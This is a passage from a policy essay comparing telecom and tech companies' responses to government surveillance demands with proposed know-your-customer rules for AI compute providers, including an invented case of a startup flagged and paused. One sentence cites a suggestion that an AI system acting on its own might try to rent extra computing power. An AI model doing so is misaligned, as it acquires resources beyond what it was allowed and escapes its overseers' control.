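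Customers who sued over bulk collection could argue that the orders covered everyone's records. Once the NSA collected records only around particular targets, ordinary customers could no longer show that theirs had been collected. The majority thought that probably nobody could challenge the programme's constitutionality unless prosecutors used evidence from it in a criminal case. The reform protected most customers from collection, but it left the carriers as almost the only parties able to contest an order in court.

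### Custody and judgment

The USA Freedom Act left call records with the carriers but gave the court most of the authority to refuse requests for them.

Leaving call records with the carriers did restrain the government. It no longer received a standing copy of almost everyone's records, which it could have misused, lost or later searched for some new purpose, and it had to name a suspect before it could get anything. This protection weakened with each delivery, because the NSA then had its own copy of the records delivered. Keeping the records also gave the carriers some influence over how much there was to find. The Act did not require them to keep call records for any fixed period, and in December 2015, according to the U.S. Code, Congress asked for a list of the companies whose policy was to keep them for 18 months or less.

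The case is much less informative about the carriers' judgment, because the law gave them little room to use it and did not let them turn down requests they considered unreasonable. The court decided whether the suspicion about a target was strong enough, and the NSA decided how to use what it received. NSA analysts noticed the bad data, which had come from the carriers, and the NSA chose to delete the records and later to suspend the programme.

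The shortage of useful intelligence does not seem to count against the Act as a restraint. Congress wanted to protect privacy, and the Act could do that even if investigators learned nothing from the records they got. The NSA's explanations for the poor results also had little to do with who held the records. The agency told the Board that phone records were unlikely to reveal a suspect's whole social network, since people also communicate in other ways. The FBI could already obtain records of a suspect's direct contacts with a grand jury subpoena and then seek further orders as new names came up.

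But the programme's low value weakens it as a precedent. The NSA had little reason to fight for an expensive system that produced almost no useful intelligence, so its decision to give the system up is poor evidence that similar limits would hold when an agency badly wanted the data. The low value also makes the remaining intrusion harder to justify, since over a billion records, even with many duplicates, is a lot to collect for two useful reports.

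### What this means for compute records

A law could leave usage records with the compute provider until an authority asks about a particular customer, or it could require the provider to report them routinely, as some AI proposals would for the largest users.

Having providers hand over records only on request protects customers better than routine reporting, but it works only if the authority already has a suspect. The NSA always started from a known phone number. A regulator looking for an undeclared training run may not have a name, and the usage records may be the only sign that the run exists. Routine reporting would help with that problem, but it would give the state a central file on what companies are doing with their machines. A reasonable compromise would be for providers to report a few basic facts about customers above a compute threshold and hand over detailed records only when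 the authority makes a specific request.

The call-records programme suggests some rules for whichever system lawmakers choose. They should set how long providers keep records, because a request is useless once the provider has deleted the data. They should also limit how far an inquiry can spread from one customer to its affiliates, resellers and business partners, and require a count of affected customers from the start. Someone should also be responsible for the records' accuracy, because providers keep usage records mainly for billing, and they may not be accurate enough to support an accusation that a developer has hidden a training run.

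Lawmakers would have to make separate provisions for the company to exercise its own judgment. They could give a provider that protects its customers from the state the right to contest lawful requests as excessive. A provider that inspects customers on the public's behalf would instead need, for example, a duty to investigate suspicious use and the authority to suspend the customer's account during the investigation. A provider with neither kind of provision would be in much the same position as the carriers after 2015, which stored the records and delivered them when told to.

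## Why did some companies resist and others comply?

Most companies that hold customers' data have more discretion than the carriers had under the 2015 call-records law. Companies facing much the same demand have often made different choices, and scholars disagree about how far to generalise about them.

### Rozenshtein's theory of resistance

Alan Rozenshtein argues that the big technology companies constrain government surveillance because they have financial and ideological reasons to resist it. Customers value privacy and may leave a company that seems too close to the authorities, and executives often have strong views of their own. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Rozenshtein worked at the Justice Department when he posted his article online in 2017, so he was not writing as an industry advocate.

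He describes three techniques. A company can insist on procedure, which means refusing informal help, giving the minimum the law requires and challenging doubtful demands in court. It can design its products to make surveillance harder, for example with encryption that the company itself cannot break. It can also lobby legislators or appeal to the public.

Google's handling of "geofence" demands, in which police seek data on the phones near a certain place at a certain time, shows how much a company can achieve by insisting on procedure. Since 2020, Google has objected to every such demand made without a search warrant, according to Tech Policy Press. In *Chatrie*, a case that reached the Supreme Court, the police had obtained a warrant because Google's policy required one, although no court had.

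Rozenshtein claims that resistance strengthens the courts and Congress. When a company helps informally, no judge sees the request and legislators may never hear of the practice, but if the company demands a court order, a judge has to review the request. A public fight can also bring in trade or foreign-policy officials, whose interests differ from those of investigators. Customers can rarely achieve any of this, partly because few could afford to sue.

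Microsoft's 2016 lawsuit fits the theory well. The company alleged that the government routinely attached secrecy orders, often with no end date, to its requests for customer data, which barred Microsoft from telling customers about the requests. Outsiders had no way to know how common these orders were. In October 2017 the Justice Department gave prosecutors stricter guidelines on secrecy orders, and Microsoft dropped the case.

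Rozenshtein still warns that "we shouldn't rely on surveillance intermediaries to cure any democratic deficits" in surveillance policy. The warning appears in *Cooperation or Resistance?*, the 2018 Harvard Law Review chapter that adopted his term. He argues that companies often have idiosyncratic views, that market pressure only roughly matches what voters want, and that a company may use a public fight to win trust it does not deserve. He also worries that once a company has used encryption to give up its own access to customers' data, a judge can no longer order it to open the data, however strong the investigators' case. Encryption of this kind protects customers most reliably, but it takes the decision away from the courts, which he hopes to strengthen.

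Samuel doubts that resistance can work well. Congress has given investigators broad powers to demand help. The All Writs Act, an old law, also lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their judgments, and courts have read it as authorising much more compelled help. Samuel adds that the executive has sometimes read the limits on its surveillance powers narrowly. He would rather restrict what data companies collect and how long they keep it. In one of his examples, a murder case in Bentonville, Arkansas, Amazon fought a warrant for recordings from a suspect's Echo, a voice-activated speaker. The suspect consented just before the hearing, Amazon promptly handed over the data, and no court ruled on the company's objections.

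### Four incentives and their cases

*Cooperation or Resistance?* argues that asking whether companies generally resist or assist is too crude, because the answer varies by company and over time. Western Union, which had helped the Army and the NSA under SHAMROCK, began cooperating informally with the government again after September 2001. In 2017, Facebook lost a court challenge to search warrants in a disability fraud case. That same year, it joined Google, Twitter and Amazon in supporting a successful campaign by internet providers to escape privacy obligations to their customers.

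The chapter names four incentives and connects them all at least partly to profit. One is public criticism. In January 2006 Google publicly refused a subpoena for the search queries of millions of users, which the Justice Department wanted in order to defend a law against online pornography. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas. Days later Google launched a censored search engine in China, which was widely condemned, and commentators suspected that it had fought the subpoena to improve its reputation. Google eventually had to hand over some of the records.

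The dates only partly support that suspicion. A New York Times article cited in the chapter reported that Google had been refusing to comply since the subpoena arrived the previous August, five months before the Chinese launch. Criticism over China may explain why Google welcomed the publicity, but it explains the refusal less well.

How a company stores its data also affects its incentive to resist. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland that prosecutors in Manhattan wanted for a narcotics case, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data stored abroad. It lost in the district court and won on appeal in 2016. Microsoft tried to store data near the customer, so its staff could easily tell which emails the ruling protected. Google and Facebook moved data around a worldwide network and would have struggled to follow the rule Microsoft wanted, so they had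 less reason to bring such a case.

Congress undid Microsoft's victory in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. The Court then declared the dispute moot. This supports part of Rozenshtein's theory, since Microsoft's refusal pushed Congress to settle a question that an old statute had left unclear, though Congress settled it mostly in the government's favour.

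The chapter's third incentive is the business model, and its example is Apple. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act, to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the terrorists who attacked San Bernardino, California. Apple challenged the order and published a letter to its customers about the importance of encryption. The FBI found another way into the phone, so the case ended without a ruling on Apple's objections. Apple did win a similar dispute in New York over a narcotics investigation. The fight was also good advertising for Apple, because it sells devices that it cannot read itself, while many of its competitors make money from users' data.

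But Apple had complied with at least seventy such orders before. Its business model can explain why it was better placed than Google to fight, but not why it started fighting when it did. That was more likely because of the backlash after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013 about the agency's use of data from technology companies.

Finally, companies listen more to customers who pay them a lot. For thirteen years, Google scanned Gmail messages to target advertisements, despite complaints from privacy advocates and ordinary users. It announced in 2017 that it would stop, apparently because business customers disliked the practice, even though Google did not scan their accounts for advertising. No government demand was involved, so this is indirect evidence about surveillance, but it fits the expectation that compute providers would be lenient with large AI developers.

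### Liability, money and secrecy

The law can make cooperation risky or safe. The internet company known as Company F probably stayed out of the NSA's programme after September 2001 partly because it worried about liability. AT&T, by contrast, began helping within days of the programme's start, according to leaked NSA documents that described it as "highly collaborative". An AT&T engineer said the company had set aside a room that seemed to exist only to copy internet traffic for the agency.

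AT&T's customers sued, but Congress granted retroactive immunity in 2008. The FISA Amendments Act required courts to dismiss such a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a written request stating that the President had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. A federal judge dismissed the main group of lawsuits, including *Hepting v. AT&T*, in 2009. The NSA's letters to the companies thus protected them, and the next company to receive one has less reason to fear lawsuits from its customers.

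Complying with a demand also costs money. Google's objections in 2006 included the burden of producing the records. The government can remove that objection by reimbursing companies, as it did for call records after 2015, but reimbursement doesn't make cooperation profitable. Government contracts could, though the best-known example, Qwest's claim that it lost federal work after turning down the NSA, remains disputed.

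Foreign customers give companies a reason to resist. Forecasts of what the Snowden leaks would cost American technology companies ranged from $35 billion to $180 billion. Those figures are not measured losses, but some customers did leave. In June 2014 the German government announced that it would end a contract with Verizon because of concerns about American surveillance.

Secrecy weakens the incentives that depend on reputation. If customers cannot learn what a company did, it gains no credit for resisting and suffers no embarrassment for complying. Yahoo still fought a secret order, which suggests that it was not acting only to protect its image.

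### Yahoo's secret challenge

In 2007 the government directed Yahoo to help with warrantless surveillance of certain customers overseas. Yahoo refused and argued before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the demand was too broad and violated the Constitution, according to The Intercept (2014). The government replied that Yahoo had no right to rely on its customers' constitutional protections. The courts rejected that argument but ruled against Yahoo on the main question.

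Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA* quotes an account by two of Yahoo's lawyers, Mark Zwillinger and Jacob Sommer, that shows how hard the secrecy made their work. The court ruled on 25 April 2008, but the lawyers could not read the decision until 29 April, and they could not take notes when they did. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government demanded an answer that day. The government had also filed documents that Yahoo was not allowed to see. The lawyers did not learn until 2014 of an earlier ruling on the surveillance procedures that might have helped them.

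When Yahoo still did not comply, the Department of Justice filed the *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, which asked the court to fine the company at least $250,000 a day and double the amount every week. At the minimum rate, the fines would have totalled about $26 million after four weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. The NZ Herald quoted the government's defence that it sought penalties only after Yahoo had lost in court and then disobeyed the order.

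Judge Reggie Walton refused to suspend the order during the appeal, according to Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine*, so Yahoo had to start handing over data while still arguing that the demand was illegal. It lost the appeal in August.

Yahoo's defeat made it harder for other technology companies to resist. With the court's permission, the government showed them documents from the case to persuade them to hand over customers' data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The FISA Amendments Act contains many of the safeguards that the appeals court considered important, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but Congress passed it in July 2008, a month before the appeals court ruled, so the ruling cannot have produced them.

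The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company in the case until 2013, and Yahoo's lawyers had expected to stay silent for 25 years, so the company almost certainly did not fight for the publicity. Its managers may have believed the demand was unconstitutional, or they may have feared lawsuits if it ever came out. Either way, the case is good evidence that companies sometimes resist for reasons other than public pressure.

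### Apple and the British government

Apple and the British government have been in dispute for almost two years over Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting. It keeps the encryption keys for backups and most other iCloud data on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a lawful order. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the Home Office had given Apple a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the setting from British users that February and challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, observes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the setting, even as it went to court.

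American officials then took up the matter, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times soon reported a new order, issued in September, which *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes as aimed only at British users. American pressure thus seems to have protected Americans but left Apple's British customers subject to the British government's demands. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

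On 19 November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's argument that even confirming this would damage national security. The judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and its contents remain secret. Both sides are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, new users in Britain still could not turn the setting on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Existing users would eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had not set a deadline.

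A government spokesperson responded that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Rozenshtein's warning about democratic deficits raises much the same concern. But the government made its argument less persuasive by trying for nearly two years to stop the public from learning that the notice existed.

### What the transparency figures show

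Technology companies publish the share of government requests that yield at least some data, which looks like a simple measure of resistance. In the first half of 2017, that share was 85% at Facebook and roughly 80% at Google and Twitter. *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries* reports that Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, together received over 230,000 American legal demands in 2022. That is more than twice their 2017 rate.

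These percentages cannot be used to distinguish lawful compliance from deference. A company that received 100 requests would report 80% if its lawyers reviewed every request and rejected 20 as legally defective. It would also report 80% if nobody reviewed the requests but 20 concerned accounts that did not exist.

*Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries* offers a better view of daily practice, drawing on 47 interviews with company staff who process search warrants and with the investigators and prosecutors who prepare them. The staff cared more about getting through the warrants than about helping or resisting the government. Investigators often described data in terms that did not match what the company held, so staff had to guess what they meant or narrow the search by date or file size. As a result, companies sometimes withheld data that a warrant covered or produced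 data that it did not. Neither outcome necessarily reflects a decision about privacy.

### When companies are most likely to resist

The famous disputes are therefore exceptions, and companies usually process the requests they receive. Because few disputes are known and others probably remain secret, any pattern among them is tentative.

Companies resist most often when they can argue that the government lacks legal authority and can ask a court to decide. Microsoft disputed the reach of an American warrant, Apple disputed the use of the All Writs Act, and Google objects to geofence demands without a warrant. Qwest's lawyers wanted the NSA to go to the surveillance court. But weak legal authority doesn't always lead companies to resist, since AT&T and the SHAMROCK companies accepted official assurances instead.

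Protection from the consequences of complying therefore matters almost as much. Company F stayed out of the NSA's programme, whereas AT&T joined and later received immunity. Resistance will probably become less common as governments get better at offering this protection in advance.

Companies are also more likely to resist when they would gain from winning. Microsoft could easily follow the rule it wanted about foreign data, and Apple was defending a feature that helped sell its phones. Publicity increases the reward, as it did for Google in 2006 and Apple in 2016, but Yahoo fought without it.

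How long a company holds out depends on what it stands to lose by refusing. Yahoo gave in when it faced fines that could have consumed a year's revenue within three months. Apple could keep fighting in Britain partly because it had a less damaging option, which was to stop offering the protection there.

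## What would know-your-customer rules ask of compute providers?

A compute provider usually loses money by restraining a customer, so most proposals for using providers as a check would legally require them to act as one. The usual model is the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes in some detail how the American government could apply such rules to AI.

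### Egan and Heim's scheme

When Egan and Heim wrote their proposal, no American provider had to verify who was renting its AI chips. They propose requiring these checks of any provider with enough advanced chips for a customer to reach a set threshold of computation. In 2023 that meant large companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. They also suggest covering companies that train models on their own machines, but leave the details to later research. Providers would have to check only customers who reach the threshold, so a university laboratory renting a few dozen chips would open an account as it does now.

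The threshold counts total operations, which a provider can estimate from the speed of the rented chips and the hours billed. Egan and Heim first suggested setting it at the amount of computation used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Two months later, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, supported a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which had just appeared in an executive order. They estimate that reaching it would take about 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of full speed for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. They want the government to review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms could justify lowering it and better defences against misuse could justify raising it.

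A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove its identity. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number, and the names of directors, board members and senior managers. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it, and record that person's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. The customer would explain in general terms how it planned to use the machines and, where relevant, who else would use them. The provider would check these answers against official registers. Egan and Heim expected a federal register of company owners, due to open in 2024, to help with this, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025, so providers would now have to do more of the ownership checks themselves.

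Tracking use is simpler, because providers already count chip-hours for billing. Egan and Heim propose warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the checks are complete before the customer crosses it. A customer whose checks were still unfinished at the threshold would lose access. Providers should know about most of these customers in advance, since an order for thousands of linked chips normally involves negotiation with a sales team. The count overstates the size of any one model, because developers experiment before the final training run. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much computation as that final run.

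The provider would also watch for red flags, which the government would define. Egan and Heim's suggestions include:

- a customer on a sanctions or export-control list
- owners, directors or managers with strong ties to a "country of concern", or large flows of data to or from one
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more computation than the most advanced current models need
- usage that does not fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer who promised only to run a finished model.

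If a customer matched a high-risk profile, the provider would report it to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The government could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules, and could fine providers that deliberately ignored the rules. Separate export rules would require a licence for above-threshold service to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations. Egan and Heim would also consider rewards for employees who report violations. They add in a footnote that an AI system acting on its own might try to rent more computing power, and that identity checks could stop it if the provider insisted on a genuine legal entity.

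### Why they prefer controlling access to controlling sales

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Egan and Heim regard this as a blunt tool, because the seller loses control once the chips leave. A few chips may be harmless on their own, but a buyer can combine them with others, resell them or put them to military use. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, so the provider knows how much each customer uses and can reduce or stop access the same day.

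Heim and Egan therefore opposed a total ban on Chinese customers, which a 2023 bill in Congress had proposed. They argued that a ban would lose American companies business and push Chinese developers towards domestic chips or foreign clouds, which the US government would be less able to monitor. They preferred to block listed organisations and monitor the rest. They also wanted providers to report every six months how much computation they sold to each region, including sales below the threshold, since a sudden rise could mean that a customer was splitting up a large project.

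The argument that a provider *could* cut off a customer's access is persuasive, but it is weaker as a prediction that one will, because somebody first needs a reason to look into the customer and act. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud, and that the case came to light only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents.

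### Four roles for a provider

A 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and colleagues makes identity checks part of a larger design. It gives compute providers four roles, which require quite different amounts of judgment.

| Role | Task | Information needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models, data and machines from theft and attack | Threats and weaknesses in its own systems | The company, above any minimum standard the state sets |
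| Record keeper | Keep details of customers and their use of compute | Identity, billing data, type and number of chips | The state decides what to keep and when to hand it over |
| Verifier | Check that customers are who they claim to be and do what they claim | The same records, customers' declarations, and technical signs of training or inference | The state writes the rule, and the company judges whether the facts fit |
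| Enforcer | Limit, suspend or end a customer's access | Evidence of a violation, from its own checks or from the authorities | The state, if the provider applies a law or order; the company, if it applies its own terms |

Security requires the least knowledge of what customers are doing. Large providers already guard their buildings and networks against ordinary criminals, but Heim and colleagues think these measures are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. They want stricter standards for data centres that hold the most advanced models. A provider can't secure these models alone, because the developer controls its own passwords, staff and software.

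Record keeping involves little judgment too. The provider stores the data, and investigators can use it after an accident to trace who trained a model and where. Heim and colleagues would in many cases have the provider release the data only on a lawful request, as the carriers did with call records after 2015. They also allow for routine reports on very large training runs.

Verification is the first task that depends on the provider's own judgment. If a developer says it used the machines to train several models, all too small to require a report, the provider has to decide whether the usage fits that account, ask for an explanation if it doesn't, and judge whether the explanation is good enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect honest customers from constant disclosure, but it would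 also make the provider the first to judge the evidence.

Enforcement can be mechanical, if the provider applies the state's rules, or highly discretionary, if it applies its own. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification, because a violation need not lead to a shutdown and the evidence for a shutdown may come from other sources, such as the police. They also mention milder measures, including slowing a customer's work, stopping a single job and imposing a fine. They call for new legal powers and an appeals process for orders that halt training.

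Officials would also make spot checks on providers and perhaps license them. They would apply extra scrutiny where a provider and a developer belong to the same firm or have close financial ties, because the two would have an incentive to agree on a false report.

### One customer, from account to suspension

In an invented example, a startup called Tarnfield asks an American provider for 16,000 H100 chips for 100 days, saying it will use them to run a translation service. That is a third of the 48,000 chips in Heim and Egan's calculation. At the same 40% of full speed, Tarnfield would need 180 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so its 100-day order falls below it. The provider checks that Tarnfield can pay and opens the account.

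On day 90 Tarnfield passes half the threshold, which sets off the first warning. A few days later the company asks to extend its contract by 100 days. The extension would take it over the threshold, so the provider begins the full identity checks. The company papers show that a foreign investment fund owns 30% of Tarnfield. The provider asks who is behind the fund and where its money comes from, and Tarnfield does not give a clear answer.

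The provider also notices that the machines exchange a great deal of data with one another and very little with the outside world, which suggests that they are training a model rather than running a translation service. When the provider asks, Tarnfield admits that it is building a new model. Changing its plans is not an offence, but a misleading statement of purpose and an unexplained source of money both match the government's red flags. The provider reports the customer at about the time of the second warning, on day 144.

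The Commerce Department could now ask for more information, let the work continue or order a pause. It orders a pause, and the provider stops the machines and preserves the records. Even without the order, Tarnfield would have lost access on day 180 if the ownership checks were incomplete. Tarnfield can appeal if lawmakers have followed Heim and colleagues' advice and provided a way to do so.

The dates depend heavily on how the provider calculates compute use. If it assumed, as a precaution, that the chips ran at full speed, Tarnfield would reach the threshold on day 72, and the original 100-day order would have required full checks before anyone signed it. The rules would have to specify the method, or two providers could treat the same order differently.

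A more serious weakness is that nobody in this story asked whether the model is dangerous. Tarnfield got into trouble because of its investors and its lack of candour. A developer with well-known American owners could have declared the same training run at the start and gone ahead, unless a separate law set a safety requirement for the provider to check. Egan and Heim partly acknowledge this when they describe KYC as groundwork for later safety rules.

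### Microsoft's support and later proposals

Microsoft had backed the idea before Egan and Heim published. In May 2023 Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, urged lawmakers to adopt a "Know Your Customer"-style system for AI, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. He gave evidence to a Senate subcommittee that September, and Digital Watch's *Microsoft Vice Chair and President Brad Smith testimony before Senate on AI* describes a broader proposal, "KY3C", which would require companies involved in AI to know their customers, the cloud infrastructure they use and the content they produce. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, also welcomed a plan for AI regulation from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley as a "strong and positive step".

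Microsoft's May 2023 blueprint, *Governing AI*, also proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, should run only in licensed data centres. The operator would need its own means of keeping the system under human control if the software's safeguards failed. A grid company could build its own data centre and apply for a licence, so it would not have to rent from Microsoft or another cloud provider.

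Microsoft's support makes KYC easier to introduce, but it is weak evidence that the rules would restrain Microsoft's own partners. The same blueprint describes a supercomputer in Iowa that Microsoft built for OpenAI's exclusive use, and Microsoft would have known that customer's identity without a KYC law. A large company can also absorb compliance costs more easily than its smaller competitors. Egan and Heim see Microsoft's attitude as useful goodwill, but they also advise the government to bring in outside experts so that the industry does not direct its own regulator.

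Asad Ramzanali proposes KYC as part of a broader argument for cloud competition in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 2026. He writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google take about two-thirds of the world's cloud revenue. KYC is the fifth of his six remedies, and he argues for it in a single paragraph, on the grounds that anonymous access to large-scale computing can enable cyberattacks and unauthorised AI training. He would also make the three companies sell their cloud businesses, require clouds to treat customers equally, make it easier to switch providers, limit foreign ownership and designate the cloud as critical infrastructure.

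Two of the other remedies could make KYC fairer. A cloud company that did not develop AI would have no models of its own to favour when it reviewed a customer. Requiring equal treatment would make it harder for a provider to use a safety check as an excuse to turn away a competitor, particularly if providers had to be open about when they deny service, as Ramzanali suggests. But a duty to serve everyone on reasonable terms could conflict with a duty to refuse risky customers. Lawmakers who wanted both would have to list acceptable grounds for refusal.

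A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied to Ramzanali in the magazine's next issue. The fellow supports KYC chiefly as a way to stop Chinese organisations from renting chips they cannot buy. Providers probably already know something about their biggest customers, the fellow argues, but this informal knowledge cannot replace verified records and regular reports. The fellow rejects the charge of surveillance because the government would learn who the customers were without seeing their content, and compares this to banking.

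*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would make KYC part of a much more drastic system, one that could halt large training runs worldwide. Providers would have to turn away unverified customers above the threshold and confirm that the rest were complying with safety rules. Penalties for providers would range from fines to criminal prosecution.

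### How well has KYC worked in banking?

American banks must identify their customers and the owners of business customers, assess the risk each customer poses, examine risky customers more closely and monitor accounts. They also file reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. These include reports of cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not the transactions look suspicious.

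Filing a suspicious-activity report requires judgment. The bank's software or staff flag something odd, such as a small shop depositing large sums that leave for another country the next morning. A bank investigator looks into it, and if the bank suspects a crime, it generally has 30 days to file a report and must not tell the customer. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report. Filing does not by itself freeze the money or close the account. FinCEN makes the reports available to law enforcement investigators, who may never look at a particular one.

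FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020. It estimated that more than 72% had used reports from banks and other financial firms in investigations between 2015 and 2018, often to find new suspects or expand a case. The reports do produce useful leads, but the survey did not measure what share were useful or how much crime they prevented.

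The millions of reports on bank customers also undermine the comparison with banking as a reply to Ramzanali on surveillance. Customers cannot find out whether they are the subject of a report, and many people would call that surveillance even if it is justified. A better defence is that a compute scheme would affect far fewer people.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, a figure that Egan and Heim cite. The GAO found that direct compliance costs at 11 banks ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million in 2018. Those costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks can't represent the whole industry, but the difference suggests that such rules are a heavier burden for small firms.

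Heavy penalties can make the reports less useful. The economist Előd Takáts explained why in "A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'" (*Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*, 2011). A bank that fails to report a criminal may face a large fine, but it loses very little by reporting an innocent customer. As fines rise, banks report weaker suspicions, and the authorities find it harder to pick out the serious ones. Takáts suggested smaller fines, and even charging banks a fee for each report.

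Banks can also avoid trouble by refusing customers who might cause it. In 2018 the GAO estimated that about 80% of banks along the border with Mexico had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. About the same share had limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high-risk. Some of those closures were surely justified, but others probably affected legitimate businesses whose accounts weren't worth the extra paperwork.

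At the other extreme, some banks do almost nothing until they get caught. Egan and Heim recount that regulators barely enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and many banks ignored them. Reports then rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers adapted too, by splitting large cash deposits into amounts below $10,000, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime.

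Large failures can still happen under a mature system, as they did at TD Bank. In October 2024 its American business pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money and to violations of the reporting laws. According to the Justice Department, the bank had held down its compliance budget for years while it grew, and between 2018 and 2024 it left about 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, without automatic monitoring. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. TD agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Treasury's $1.3 billion share as proof that KYC enforcement can be serious. It can, but these penalties came years after the laundering began. A similar delay would be much worse for AI, because the developer would have finished its model by the time a regulator fined the negligent provider.

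### What would be different for AI?

The small number of customers is the strongest reason to expect compute providers to do better than banks. In 2023, Egan and Heim thought fewer than a dozen organisations trained models at the scale of 10²⁶ operations. A provider could assign experienced staff to each of them, and the government could read every report. They expected the number to grow, because the computation used in training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest runs would grow between eightfold and sixty-fourfold in three years, and a fixed threshold would cover many more developers.

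Having few customers also makes each one harder to lose. A bank can close a shopkeeper's account with little effect on its profits, but a provider as reliant on long contracts as CoreWeave cannot easily drop a large developer. Fear of a fine might therefore lead a provider to turn away a medium-sized startup with Chinese investors while giving its largest customer the benefit of the doubt. Providers would then be dropping inconvenient clients, as banks have done, while doing little about the most powerful developers.

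The other main difference is that investigators have learned from decades of court cases how criminals launder money, and the underlying conduct is illegal. AI has no comparable record, and training a dangerous model may break no law. Most of Egan and Heim's red flags therefore concern the customer's identity, nationality and funding. Those are sensible signs of export-control evasion, but they are little help in judging whether a project is reckless. Only an unusually large request for computation concerns the project itself, and every developer trying to build the world's most capable model would trigger that flag.

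Banking also has institutions that AI lacks. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, including money for 350 staff. The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards, and 166 national agencies exchange intelligence through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim want a similar international organisation for compute. Until one exists, the officials who receive a provider's reports may understand the subject less well than the provider does.

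### Objections and replies

Critics worry that the rules would burden small developers. Heim and Egan reply that bank rules affect every customer, whereas their proposal would apply only to projects costing hundreds of millions of dollars. This is convincing for developers as long as the threshold stays high, but less so for small providers, which would need lawyers, monitoring tools and trained staff to serve even one large customer. Heim and colleagues concede that the rules could strengthen the biggest cloud companies, and suggest that public agencies provide standards and free software to help others comply.

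The usual answer to privacy concerns is that providers need only billing records and general technical measurements, not access to a customer's code or data. European data-protection law also mainly protects individuals, and the customers here would be companies. But the identity checks collect personal details about directors and owners, including their home addresses. Usage figures can also be commercially sensitive, because they could reveal to a competitor when a developer had begun a very large training run. A scheme would need strict limits on who could see the information, particularly inside a provider that builds its own models.

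Customers might also move abroad. Egan and Heim expected this to happen slowly, because American companies owned most of the world's largest data centres and customers often need machines nearby or must keep data in a particular country. But they accepted that rules in one country would become less effective over time. The American government could offer chips only to countries that adopted similar rules, but that would work only while America and its allies remained ahead in chipmaking. Heim and colleagues warn that some governments might advertise light regulation to attract data centres, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. To reassure allies, they suggest that an American provider could report a foreign customer to that customer's own government, which could then share some information with the American government.

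A customer could instead stay in the country and split its work among several providers, as money launderers do with deposits. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be impractical at the largest scale. If the threshold sat just above current models and the next generation needed ten times as much computation, a developer would need about ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. The argument is weaker for a project only slightly over the threshold, which could be split between two providers. Splitting is also getting easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which a training run spread over separate groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the usual connection speed.

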